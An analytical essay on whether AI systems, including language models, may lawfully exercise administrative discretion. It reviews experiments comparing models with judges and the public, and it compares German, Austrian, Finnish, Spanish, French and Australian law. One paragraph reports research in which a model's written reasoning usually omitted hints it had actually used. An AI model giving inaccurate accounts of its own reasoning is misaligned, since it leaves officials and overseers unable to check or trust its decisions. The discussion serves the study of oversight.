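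Records of officials' discretion can reflect when a decision was made as well as policy. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) studies frontline officials, such as caseworkers, who sometimes override the official policy on whom to prioritise for services. Overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Pokharel models discretion as a limited supply of overrides for a fixed period, with an official using one whenever the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes as time passes and the supply shrinks. A family refused help on a Thursday late in the financial year might therefore have had the same claim as a family that received it on a Monday early in the year. A system trained on the two records would treat the different outcomes as the result of differences between the families.

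### Comparisons with judges and the public

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. Across its four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o, like students who had taken the same experiment, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Changing the prompts did not make it behave more like the judges.

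It is unclear whether the judges or the model did better. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are for. A judge should not go easier on a war criminal for being likeable, but an official with a power meant for mercy must respond to hardship. The experiment did not test whether a model would do that, and one that ignores legally irrelevant sympathy might still give sympathy weight when the law calls for it.

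In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models, which it does not name, applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner thought the models' way of applying the rules might be a weakness as well as a strength, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

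Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested much newer models on 128 real criminal cases from a collection covering 18 countries. Each model received the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, and had to choose the charge, the outcome and the sentence. Lawyers had written three judgments for every case. One recorded what the court decided, one applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers measured which of the three judgments each model's outcome most resembled.

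GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 of the 128 cases, and seven of its eight misses were closer to the rigid judgment. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the court in 108 cases, and 15 of its 20 misses were rigid. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that anyone can download, matched the court in only 44 cases and resembled the unsupported judgment in 58. The commercial models' misses were therefore mostly rigid, as Posner and Saran would expect, but there are few of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's split of seven rigid misses and five unsupported ones could easily be chance.

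Agreement with courts in more than 90% of cases is impressive for a task that involves weighing circumstances. But these were concluded cases with public recordings, so some models' training data may have included reports of them, even though the researchers changed the participants' names. Matching one court's sentence also does not show that a model would classify a different sentence as equally lawful.

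Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models with the public instead of judges. They asked 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025 about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but on 20 questions the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people, and the models' answers were usually more uniform. On the landlord question, almost all the models answered 24 hours.

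In practice, people and models differed most on how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing a person after a final order, so the models may have been repeating a rule when the question required a judgement. That can explain only part of the difference, because the models' answers varied much more than people's did on this question.

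Patel and colleagues also report that the models tended to favour the government and companies. For example, the median wait before a criminal trial was 12 weeks in the models' answers and six in people's. The pattern is not uniform, since the models gave a lower figure than people did for what a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate. The researchers call these findings preliminary and did not write the questions to detect such a bias. An official with a full file also has a very different task from someone giving a number without any facts.

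None of these experiments gave officials and models the same public-interest files. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of language models in immigration decisions, described their possible biases in public administration as under-explored. The evidence from criminal courts on what models can do is encouraging, but an agency would need to run its own test before relying on it for disclosure or visa decisions.

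### Sensitivity to wording

Two applicants with the same facts will describe them differently, and their wording should not decide the result. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models were sensitive to small changes in the wording of questions about legal meaning. It also describes two earlier tests on the same five scenarios. The first used 20 paraphrases of each, while the second, by Choi, used 2,000 and found the models unreliable in ways that differed between models.

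*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports the opposite. Its results converged across model families, settings and versions of the prompt, and people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. Newer models and the choice of task may each explain some of the difference. Both findings may also be true, because a model can give the same answer to nearly every paraphrase of an easy case and still change its answer when a close case is reworded. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the more ambitious claim that language models can make judging more objective. Even if every model gave the same answer, the result would still depend on a person's choice of question.

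A model's decisions can depend on tone as well as wording. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The basic facts stayed the same while the defendant's background and courtroom statement varied. Emotional statements could make the verdict more severe, perhaps because they read as a sign of guilt. The political ideology assigned to each simulated juror also had a strong effect. Human juries show similar tendencies, but a simulated juror's ideology, unlike a human's, can be set by editing a line of text. In an agency, whoever writes the model's instructions could change policy just as easily.

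The disclosure agency could measure how often wording alone changes the system's result by having staff reword each of 200 files in three ways without altering the facts. Even if the result changes for only 14 files, or 7 per cent, those are likely to be the closest cases, where the agency most needs judgement.

### Checking the reasons and the result

Posner said in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not explain its decisions, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have since replaced it and may do better, but an agency would have to test whether they do.

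Sales noted that judges resist new reasons from officials who have had time to think about a legal challenge. He thought courts might in principle be more flexible with automated systems, which often cannot give reasons when they make a decision, but should look carefully at later reasons when the responsible official cannot explain the result. Language models complicate this approach because they give reasons immediately. These reasons look like a record of the decision, but may be as much a rationalisation as a letter written six months later.

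An agency can test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts. Suppose the model's output on the immigration request is a refusal, with the lie on the earlier application listed as the main reason. Staff can delete the lie and run the file again. If the result is still a refusal, it probably did not depend on the lie. Staff can also change the man's nationality, which the reasons never mention, and see whether the result changes. In this respect a model is easier to examine than a minister, who cannot forget the file and decide it again, although staff can test only the facts they think of changing.

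Using other models as examiners is riskier. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was measured 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 for the three human graders. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the human consensus, at between 0.16 and 0.33. Because the humans agreed so little with one another, these weak correlations do not prove that the models graded badly, but an agency still should not treat agreement among three models as confirmation that their grades are right.

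*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) comes closer to the problem of discretion by comparing how three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 exam answers. The examiners and models largely agreed when the marking rules covered the point, but when the rules did not cover it, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none, including the more capable ones, reproduced the minority's reading.

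The study was small, with fifteen answers and three examiners, but the result suggests a problem with choosing a model because it agrees with most officials. The agency would be selecting against a view that a conscientious official could lawfully hold. If humans made the decisions, officials who held that view would at least decide some cases, and a supervisor or tribunal might come to prefer their view.

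### Capability and authority

Better models could largely settle whether learning systems can match human judgement. Researchers can give models and experienced officials the same files and count the disagreements, and the results on criminal cases suggest that the gap may already be small in some fields. Better models could also help with part of the question about verification, if their answers stayed the same under rewording and their stated reasons held up when the facts were changed. But no improvement will produce a single correct answer to check against in cases where the law permits several outcomes. In those cases, an agency can verify only that a decision took account of the relevant facts and stayed within the law.

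A system's authority to make a decision depends on the law, regardless of how good the system is. Sales told the government lawyers that a public body considering automation must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by automated means. He added that nobody can assume that the Carltona principle, or a statutory power to delegate to another person, covers an automated system. Even the best immigration judge in the country cannot exercise the minister's personal power, while Parliament could give that power to a mediocre program with a short amendment.

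Lord Sales's lecture makes one argument about what AI can do and another about who may lawfully decide. He said that AI is not well suited to evaluative judgements, such as whether somebody is "of good character", but added "certainly at the moment". He based this partly on systems that apply rigid criteria to the facts. That is a poor description of a language model, and the criminal-case results from 2026 are a reason to re-examine the claim. He also said that it may be unlawful to use a system without oversight by the person who holds the discretion. That argument will be just as strong when the models improve, unless Parliament changes who holds the power.

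Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, explore an arrangement in which a language model helps draft the opinion, while the judge keeps ultimate control of the reasoning and responsibility for the decision. Formal authority stays with the judge, but a judge who signs nearly everything the model drafts may be responsible for decisions without controlling the reasoning behind them.

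Posner said that when a case is so close that it could go either way, he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Making a model more capable would not give anyone a reason to prefer its choice in such a case to a minister's, because only the minister has to answer for the result.

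## Laws that keep discretionary decisions for people

Several European legislatures have adopted general rules on which decisions software may make, and Germany's is among the strictest. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which Parliament added in 2016, covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits or demands for fees. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

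The German states have their own procedure acts. A bill before the Hessischer Landtag, the parliament of Hesse, followed the federal Act's provision on fully automated decisions to keep the wording uniform. When the states allowed public broadcasters to issue licence-fee notices automatically, they also excluded decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment. These notices are easy to automate because every household owes the same amount unless it has an exemption.

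### Discretion and the margin of assessment

Suppose an Act provides that an authority may pay up to €300 towards the heating bill of a household in hardship. The word "may" gives the authority discretion over whether to pay and how much. Section 40 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the authority to use that discretion within its legal limits and for the purpose for which it was granted. A court can check whether the authority did so, but it cannot change the amount just because it would have been more generous.

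German courts normally treat an open term such as "hardship" as a question of law and decide for themselves whether the facts meet it. An authority has a margin of assessment only where the courts accept that the legislature meant the authority to make the final decision. The standard example is marking a state examination. A court can set aside a mark if the examiner misread an answer or counted something irrelevant, but it does not re-mark the essay.

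The exclusion in section 35a therefore covers fewer decisions than it appears to. German trade law requires an authority to ban a trader who is "unreliable" if the ban is necessary to protect the public or the firm's employees. Deciding whether a trader is unreliable requires evaluation, as does the "fit and proper person" test in the security-licence example. But the authority has no margin of assessment, because the courts review its evaluation in full, and no discretion, because the ban is compulsory. It could therefore automate the ban if a legal provision permitted it. The same is true of decisions that depend on a public-interest condition, unless the law also gives the authority discretion or the courts have recognised a margin of assessment.

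The legislature made this exclusion because discretion and margins of assessment require a person to assess the individual case and decide it. Under German law, an authority that fails to use its discretion at all acts unlawfully, much as an Australian official does by fettering a discretion. An authority using a program that always paid €300 would make this mistake in every case. The separate requirement of a specific legal provision makes the legislature, or a ministry writing regulations, consider whether a type of decision is simple enough to automate before an agency does so.

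Section 35a does not stop Parliament from passing a special law that lets software exercise a particular discretion, because conflicting federal provisions take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Tax and social security

Germany's tax and social-security authorities have their own procedural codes, which set a different test. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess tax by automated means alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by filling in the box on the return for information that the standard fields do not capture. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code uses the same test for benefits. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts supplied by the claimant that the automatic procedure would have missed.

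Section 35a limits automation to certain types of decision, while the tax and social-security provisions also require officials to handle some individual cases within those types. Suppose two musicians claim the cost of a room at home on their tax returns. One enters the amount in the usual field, and the other explains in the free-text box that she also teaches there and shares the rent with her orchestra. The second return should go to an official, even though neither involves discretion.

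Neither provision lists discretion as a bar to automation. If the finance ministry has ordered it for a class of cases, the Fiscal Code lets software attach conditions to a tax assessment, such as marking it as open to later review. Ministry officials then exercise the discretion once, in general terms, and the program applies their choice. It is less clear how far an authority could do the same with a discretionary social benefit. The need for discretion may itself be a reason for an official to handle the case, but the text of section 31a does not settle this.

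The case-by-case test is more flexible, but a person or a system has to notice the unusual case. A taxpayer who does not know what the box is for may leave it blank. The Fiscal Code partly compensates by requiring tax offices that use automated risk checks to select enough returns at random for officials to examine fully. These examinations can also reveal the kinds of case that the automated checks miss.

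### When discretion leaves only one lawful outcome

German lawyers disagree about whether section 35a still applies when an authority has discretion on paper but only one lawful choice in practice, which they call a reduction of discretion to zero. For example, a building authority can usually choose whether to order an owner to secure a dangerous wall, but if the wall leans over the path to a school and could fall any day, doing nothing would be unlawful. Some commentators argue that a program could issue the order in such a case because no discretion remains. Others reply that the authority has to weigh all the circumstances to know that only one outcome is left, and that section 35a reserves that weighing for people.

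The reply is more convincing, because a program that found the danger grave enough to rule out every other choice would already have done the evaluation. The argument for automation is stronger where the courts have held that certain recorded facts always lead to the same result. But the legislature could then remove the doubt by replacing "may" with "must" for those cases.

A similar dispute concerns internal guidelines. Suppose the ministry tells the heating authority to pay €300 to every applicant whose monthly income is below €1,200. The constitutional principle of equality generally binds a German authority to its own consistent practice, so an applicant with €1,150 can insist on the usual payment. Supporters of automation argue that the ministry exercised the discretion when it wrote the guideline and that a program would only apply it.

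But the authority must still depart from its guidelines in an unusual case. An applicant with an income of €1,230 may run a ventilator at home and have an electricity bill three times the average. Another may have an income of €1,150 and €400,000 in savings. A program that refused the first and paid the second would follow the guideline without using the discretion. On the ordinary reading of section 35a, even the routine payments are outside its scope, because the Act gives the authority discretion, however predictably the authority uses it.

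The German government plans to amend the Administrative Procedure Act to make deemed approvals the rule. A deemed approval is a permit that counts as granted because the authority missed its deadline. At present, this happens only where a specific provision requires it. According to a government progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026), the interior ministry has drafted wording for the change and was discussing it with the states in June 2026. The change would leave the ban on automated discretion in place, but more applicants could receive permits without an official or a program having judged their cases.

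### Austria's bill

Austrian law has so far required a human decision even when no judgement is needed. Under section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act, an official must approve every written decision, including those that machines produce in large numbers. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the government's notes to its 2026 bill, explain that the constitution does not require this. In 1987 the Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions" that could not be traced to any particular person's thinking. But it required the authority named on the decision to have caused it and to have a determining influence over how the system produced it.

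The bill would add a section 18a on fully automated written decisions. The text in Parlament Österreich's *Textgegenüberstellung*, which prints the proposal beside the current law, lets the highest authority in a field choose by regulation which matters to automate. If it has not covered a matter, the authority that decides the cases can do so itself. The matter must be suitable in view of the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. The authority must also make sure that:

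- the system is technically traceable to a sufficient degree;
- a competent authority has tested it before use and documented the tests;
- the authority can intervene in the process;
- continuing checks keep the decisions lawful.

The authority must publish a list of the matters it automates, and it may use the system only in proceedings that begin after publication. Each decision must carry a notice that it is fully automated.

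Section 18a has no exclusion for discretionary decisions. According to the notes to the ministry's earlier draft (Parlament Österreich, also titled *Erläuterungen*), discretion or a margin of assessment does not by itself rule out full automation. The notes cite legal writers who think software can exercise discretion if the administration can settle in advance how it will be used, through regulations or internal orders. The ministry thus accepted the argument about guidelines from the German debate. The notes add that a matter is more suitable for full automation when its facts and legal questions are simple.

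The ministry's draft also allowed for learning systems. According to the notes, such a system may rely on factors outside the law without anyone noticing, so the authority should be able to trace the training data as well as test the system. The system normally could not change how it reaches its results on its own, for instance by learning from new decisions. If the law changed, the system would have to be approved and tested again.

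The government has described a narrower use than the text allows. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, were suitable and that individual building permits were not meant. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence. The opposition Greens objected in *Grüne/Zorba* (2026) that the law is not limited to simple mass procedures. They are right about the wording. A court might read such a limit into the word "suitable", but an authority could plausibly argue that more decisions become suitable as the technology improves.

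*Beilage Offener Brief*, a briefing by the digital-rights group Epicenter.works, criticised the bill for leaving the permitted uses to be set by regulation. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, said in its comments on the draft that a human being must have final responsibility, while the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority".

The bill mainly protects people after the decision, by letting anyone who receives a fully automated decision object within two weeks without giving reasons. The decision then lapses, and the authority may not use section 18a for the new one, so an official has to approve it. This is more generous than an ordinary appeal because the person doesn't have to find the error in the software. But an applicant who received €180 of a possible €300 for heating might not risk objecting, because they would lose the €180 until an official decided again.

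The ministry's draft would also have let people refuse automation at the start of a case, but the government dropped this right from the bill. The authority can cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative for two months, down from the three or six months suggested in the draft. The Greens contrasted those two months with the two weeks citizens get. The difference matters more for someone in hospital or with poor German than for someone who reads the letter promptly.

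The bill also covers some penalties. Austrian authorities issued about 5.8 million anonymous traffic and similar penalties in 2024, according to the impact assessment in Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*. A regulation fixes the amounts of these penalties in advance, so little is left to judge. But section 18a would also apply to penal orders, in which the authority can set a fine of up to €600, for example after a speed camera records an offence. Setting the amount is a discretionary choice unless another rule fixes it. People would contest penalties through the existing procedure rather than the new objection.

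APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house, the National Council, passed the bill on 23 September 2026. The three governing parties voted for it. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reported that the law extends to cases with discretion or margins of assessment, and that the upper house still had to approve it, which was expected to be a formality. Under the bill, the changes would take effect at the end of the day they are officially published.

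### Finland's test of individual consideration

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Section 53e allows automated decisions if the authority has judged beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In both cases, the system must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law and its own prior consideration.

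The second situation suits powers that mix calculation with judgement. For the heating grant, an official could decide whether the household with the ventilator is in hardship and record the answer, and a program could then work out the payment and issue the decision. Under German law, an official would have to adopt the whole decision to reach a similar result. The Finnish test does not depend on how closely courts review a term, so it also covers evaluations such as "unreliable", which section 35a would allow a program to make.

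The requirement for processing rules excludes a system that works out its own criteria from past cases. An authority could still use a learning system for other work, such as sorting incoming post. A person affected by an automated decision must also be able to ask for a free review by a human, unless the decision granted everything they requested.

Such laws depend heavily on authorities being honest about which cases need individual consideration. An agency with a backlog of 60,000 applications has a reason to conclude that none do. Finland's public information management legislation provides some control by requiring an authority to adopt a documented decision before using an automated decision system. A court or supervisor can then compare the authority's reasoning with the statute.

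### Objective criteria in Catalonia and Spain's "reserve of humanity"

Article 44 of Catalonia's Law 26/2010 limits automation to administrative acts that an authority can adopt using a program based on objective criteria and parameters. It does not mention discretion. "Hardship" is not an objective criterion, so the heating grant can be automated under the article only if the authority may replace it with one, such as "income below €1,200". The article leaves this unclear, and *Davis* left a similar uncertainty in Australia about what counts as objective.

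Spain's national legislation has no equivalent limit on which decisions agencies can automate. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated action as an act carried out entirely electronically without a public employee's direct intervention. An administration must name in advance the bodies responsible for specifying, programming, supervising and, where appropriate, auditing the system, and the body that answers for challenges to its decisions. This helps applicants find out whom to sue.

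Spanish scholars have proposed a "reserve of humanity". Juli Ponce Solé, an administrative lawyer in Barcelona, argues that software should not fully exercise discretion because good administration requires due care and empathy, which he thinks machines lack. His point about empathy is weaker, because an official can refuse a request without empathy and a language model can produce a considerate letter. The requirement of due care is easier to apply, since a court can examine whether anyone considered the relevant facts.

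The Spanish government's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides for automated ones with adequate safeguards. The charter is not binding, whereas Catalonia's limit is law but covers only Catalan administrations.

### France's limit on systems that revise their rules

In French law, whether a decision may be automated depends more on how the system works than on the kind of decision. In June 2018, in a ruling on data-protection legislation (decision 2018-765 DC), the Constitutional Council accepted that an administration could decide individual cases by algorithm alone, because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the administration had defined in advance. The Council did not exclude discretionary decisions, so an authority might automate the €1,200 guideline, though a person could still challenge the result and officials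 could not decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone. The legislation also forbids fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, which would matter for the applicant with the ventilator.

The council added that the responsible authority must control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Article 47 of the current French data-protection act includes the duty to control and explain the system.

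A model that updates itself overnight from the previous day's decisions clearly breaks this limit, but a language model that changes only when the agency approves a new version arguably does not. The duty to explain may be a greater obstacle, given doubts about whether a model's written reasons are accurate. The requirement for criteria defined in advance is also hard to meet if nobody can say how much weight the model gives to each fact.

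The table applies these laws to the heating grant. The last column assumes a trained model that stays fixed until the authority approves a new version.

| Law | Main limit | Software applies the €1,200 guideline | A trained model decides on hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, s 35a | No discretion or margin of assessment, and a specific legal basis | Barred on the ordinary reading | Barred, because the payment remains discretionary |
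| Austria, proposed s 18a | A suitable matter named in law, with testing and control | Probably allowed | Possible if sufficiently traceable |
| Finland, s 53e | Nothing left that needs case-by-case consideration | Possible for routine cases | Barred |
| Catalonia, art 44 | Objective criteria and parameters | Arguable | Doubtful |
| France, 2018 ruling and data-protection act | Criteria set in advance, no uncontrolled revision, an explanation for the person | Allowed if the authority meets the other conditions | Doubtful unless the authority can explain the result |

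### A clear line in the wrong place

The German rule is easy to apply before anyone has bought software, because a lawyer can usually tell from the Act whether a power involves discretion. A better model will not change the answer. Under Austria's test, a matter may become suitable for automation because technology has improved, so the authority's legal power depends partly on an assessment of the system. This allows useful progress, but an authority may be tempted to treat good test results as proof that the decision no longer needs a person.

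The rule also gives some protection to an applicant whose case a policy did not foresee, because an authority cannot only have a program apply the policy. This is the strongest reason for a rule like section 35a. For the same reason, the rule should also cover open standards such as "unreliable", because applying them can require as much individual consideration as exercising a discretion, and Finland's wording covers them better.

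Section 35a also prevents some automation that would harm nobody. Suppose an authority may extend a filing deadline by 14 days and has granted every first request for years. If 10,000 people ask, an official who spends 30 seconds on each request will need about 83 hours. The legislature could solve this by giving everyone a right to one extension. It could also let software grant discretionary requests in full but send every possible refusal to an official. That would work for deadlines but not for grants from a limited budget, where paying one applicant leaves less for the next.

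The more serious gap is that section 35a does not cover systems that only recommend. It applies to decisions issued "entirely" by automatic means, so an authority barred from automating the heating grant could have a model propose each result and an official sign it. An official who signed 400 proposals in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. EU data-protection law may still treat some of these decisions as automated, but section 35a sets no minimum for the official's involvement.

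Parlament Österreich's notes to the Austrian bill treat a decision as fully automated if no official has checked and confirmed its content before it goes out. They give the example of a machine-written draft that remains a human decision because an official has examined it comprehensively. It is unclear whether signing after a glance would be enough. Section 18a itself does not include these details, and an applicant would find it hard to prove how long anyone had spent on her file. If the authority presents a barely checked decision as human, she does not get two protections that apply to openly automated decisions: notice that software produced the decision, and the new objection that lets her have an official decide again.

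## Laws that allow automated discretion under conditions

Germany's section 35a rules out full automation wherever an authority has discretion. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Italy have no such general bar. In those countries, the legality of automating a discretionary decision may depend on whether a statute authorises the software, how badly a wrong decision would harm the applicant, or how she can get a person to review her case. An automated refusal can meet one of these conditions but not another.

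### Australia's authorising provisions

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, added in 2001, lets the Secretary of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions that the Secretary may make under social security law. The programs must operate under the Secretary's control, and their decisions count as the Secretary's own.

Read literally, the section covers both calculating a pension and deciding whether to waive a debt because of the debtor's special circumstances. Section 495A of the Migration Act is just as broad. But permission to use a program does not change the power being exercised, and somebody still has to consider whether this debtor's circumstances are special. A program that refused a waiver to everyone earning over $60,000 would fetter the discretion, even if the Secretary had properly arranged for its use. One could argue that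 Parliament accepted some rigidity when it allowed computers to make "decisions" without excluding any kind. The courts have not settled the point, so an agency that relies on such a section to automate a discretion takes a legal risk.

A search by the Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Parliament passed them one at a time over more than two decades. Some cover only particular decisions, while others cover everything an agency does under an Act, including activities such as monitoring a business. Some only give authority, while others add safeguards. For example, a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders requires the head of the communications regulator to publish which provisions the agency has automated. An agency therefore has to check the wording of its own Act, because an Act that lets a program make "decisions"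 may not let it start investigations.

Agencies need no such authority for ordinary office work, such as sorting a minister's letters.

### The named person and the drafters' requirements

According to the March 2026 note by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a new provision must name the person responsible for automated decisions, usually the minister, the head of the department or the agency's chief executive. Under the note, this should be a natural person, but it can also be the agency itself where the agency is a separate legal entity. These two rules are hard to reconcile.

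The duty to name a person responsible for automated decisions helps an applicant who goes to court, but it does not require that person to read any file. A department head who is legally responsible for 300,000 automated decisions a year will have seen almost none of them, and can in practice answer only for how the department built and checked the system.

An agency that wants a system to exercise discretion or make an evaluative judgement should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking the drafters to start. According to the note, there are extra requirements if the system uses artificial intelligence, and agencies should work out in advance whether a tribunal can review a decision that an official substitutes for the computer's. The note is guidance and states that it is not official policy.

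According to the drafters, Senate committees also examine whether a provision would let a system make discretionary or evaluative decisions, whether the system could fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly, and whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. Brennan and colleagues cite parliamentary committee reports from 2018 and 2024 that raised concerns about such provisions. The committees can embarrass a minister into adding a safeguard, but they cannot stop a bill that has majority support.

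### The *Pintarich* letter

Australian appeal courts have come closest to deciding whether a discretion needs a human mind in a case about a badly worded tax letter. A Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest on it, and the Commissioner of Taxation had a discretion to waive some or all of the interest. In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office wrote to him agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which the letter said included the interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because the letter had been a mistake. An official had typed some details into a template, a computer had generated the letter, and nobody had checked the wording before it went out.

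In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The tax office's letter to Pintarich was an outward act, but no official had considered whether to remit the interest and concluded that the tax office should. Pintarich therefore had no decision to rely on. The High Court refused him permission to appeal.

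Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked what the letter conveyed to someone who received it in those circumstances. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies make decisions, sometimes without any human mental input. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an official could send what looked like a decision and then disown it because of what he had or had not been thinking.

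The dissent is fairer to taxpayers, who can read a letter but cannot know what an official was thinking. Under the majority's approach, if a computer rejects an application and no official has thought about it, the agency might argue that there is no decision to challenge. The applicant could still ask a court to order the agency to decide, but that is a poorer remedy than having a bad decision set aside.

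Provisions like section 6A avoid this problem by treating the computer's output as the named person's decision. *Pintarich* therefore supports the drafters' insistence on express authority. It gives weaker support to the view that an official must exercise every discretion personally, because the majority was interpreting a power that nobody had deliberately automated and did not consider what Parliament could achieve with clear words.

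### An express power to automate discretion

On 19 August 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a bill to amend the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says the bill expressly allows computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claimant meets a requirement. Brennan and colleagues, who criticised the original bill, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated discretion.

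The program follows a standard operating procedure that the agency's chief executive has already written, rather than weighing anything itself. The procedure lists circumstances in which the answer is always yes and circumstances in which it is always no. The chief executive must be satisfied that a program can identify each circumstance objectively and that the listed answer is the one they would give. A case that fits none of the circumstances goes to a person. This is close to the method that the drafters suggested in their 2025 note and dropped in their 2026 note.

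The memorandum's example is a claim for inexpensive equipment. The program could approve an item that costs less than a set amount, appears on a list and is consistent with the participant's existing plan. If the limit were $1,500, the program would approve a listed shower chair at $900 at once, while one at $1,600 would go to an official, who might well approve it too. Mistakes under a rule like this would mostly cost the government money.

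The "always no" list is more worrying. Suppose the procedure refuses any claim lodged more than a year late, and one claimant missed the date because she was in a coma, which whoever wrote the rule did not foresee. Her case fits the rule, so the program does not refer it to anyone. The chief executive can replace the program's decision with the correct or preferable one and backdate it, but has no duty to consider a request to do so, according to Brennan and colleagues. They also object that the chief executive cannot delegate this power, so every request has to pass through one office. They would allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person affected.

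The department replies that participants have the same review rights as if a person had made the decision. That should help the woman who was in a coma, provided the law gives her a right of review for that type of decision and she knows how to use it. Brennan and colleagues feared that the scheme would block internal review, because the chief executive is barred from reviewing decisions they were involved in. The memorandum describes a subsection that lifts this bar for decisions the chief executive is only treated as having made.

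Parliament controls which discretions the agency may automate, but the chief executive decides how the program will use them. The bill lists the provisions that the agency may automate, and the minister can add others by an instrument that either House can veto. The chief executive's decisions are set out in the operating procedures, which are public but which Parliament cannot veto. The government also agreed to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they begin, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A week gives people little time to get a rule changed after reading it.

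### The promised federal framework

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation that closed in January 2025. Its summary, *Automated decision-making reform*, records 41 public submissions. It also reports a survey that only 20 people answered, none of whom wanted looser rules for computers than for people.

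In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and promised fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but did not settle how agencies should treat discretion.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework the royal commission recommended still does not exist. Her bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). This would bring Australia closer to Germany, at least for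 decisions that significantly affect people. Bills without government support rarely pass the Australian parliament, so hers is more useful as a sign of what the government's critics want than as a guide to future law.

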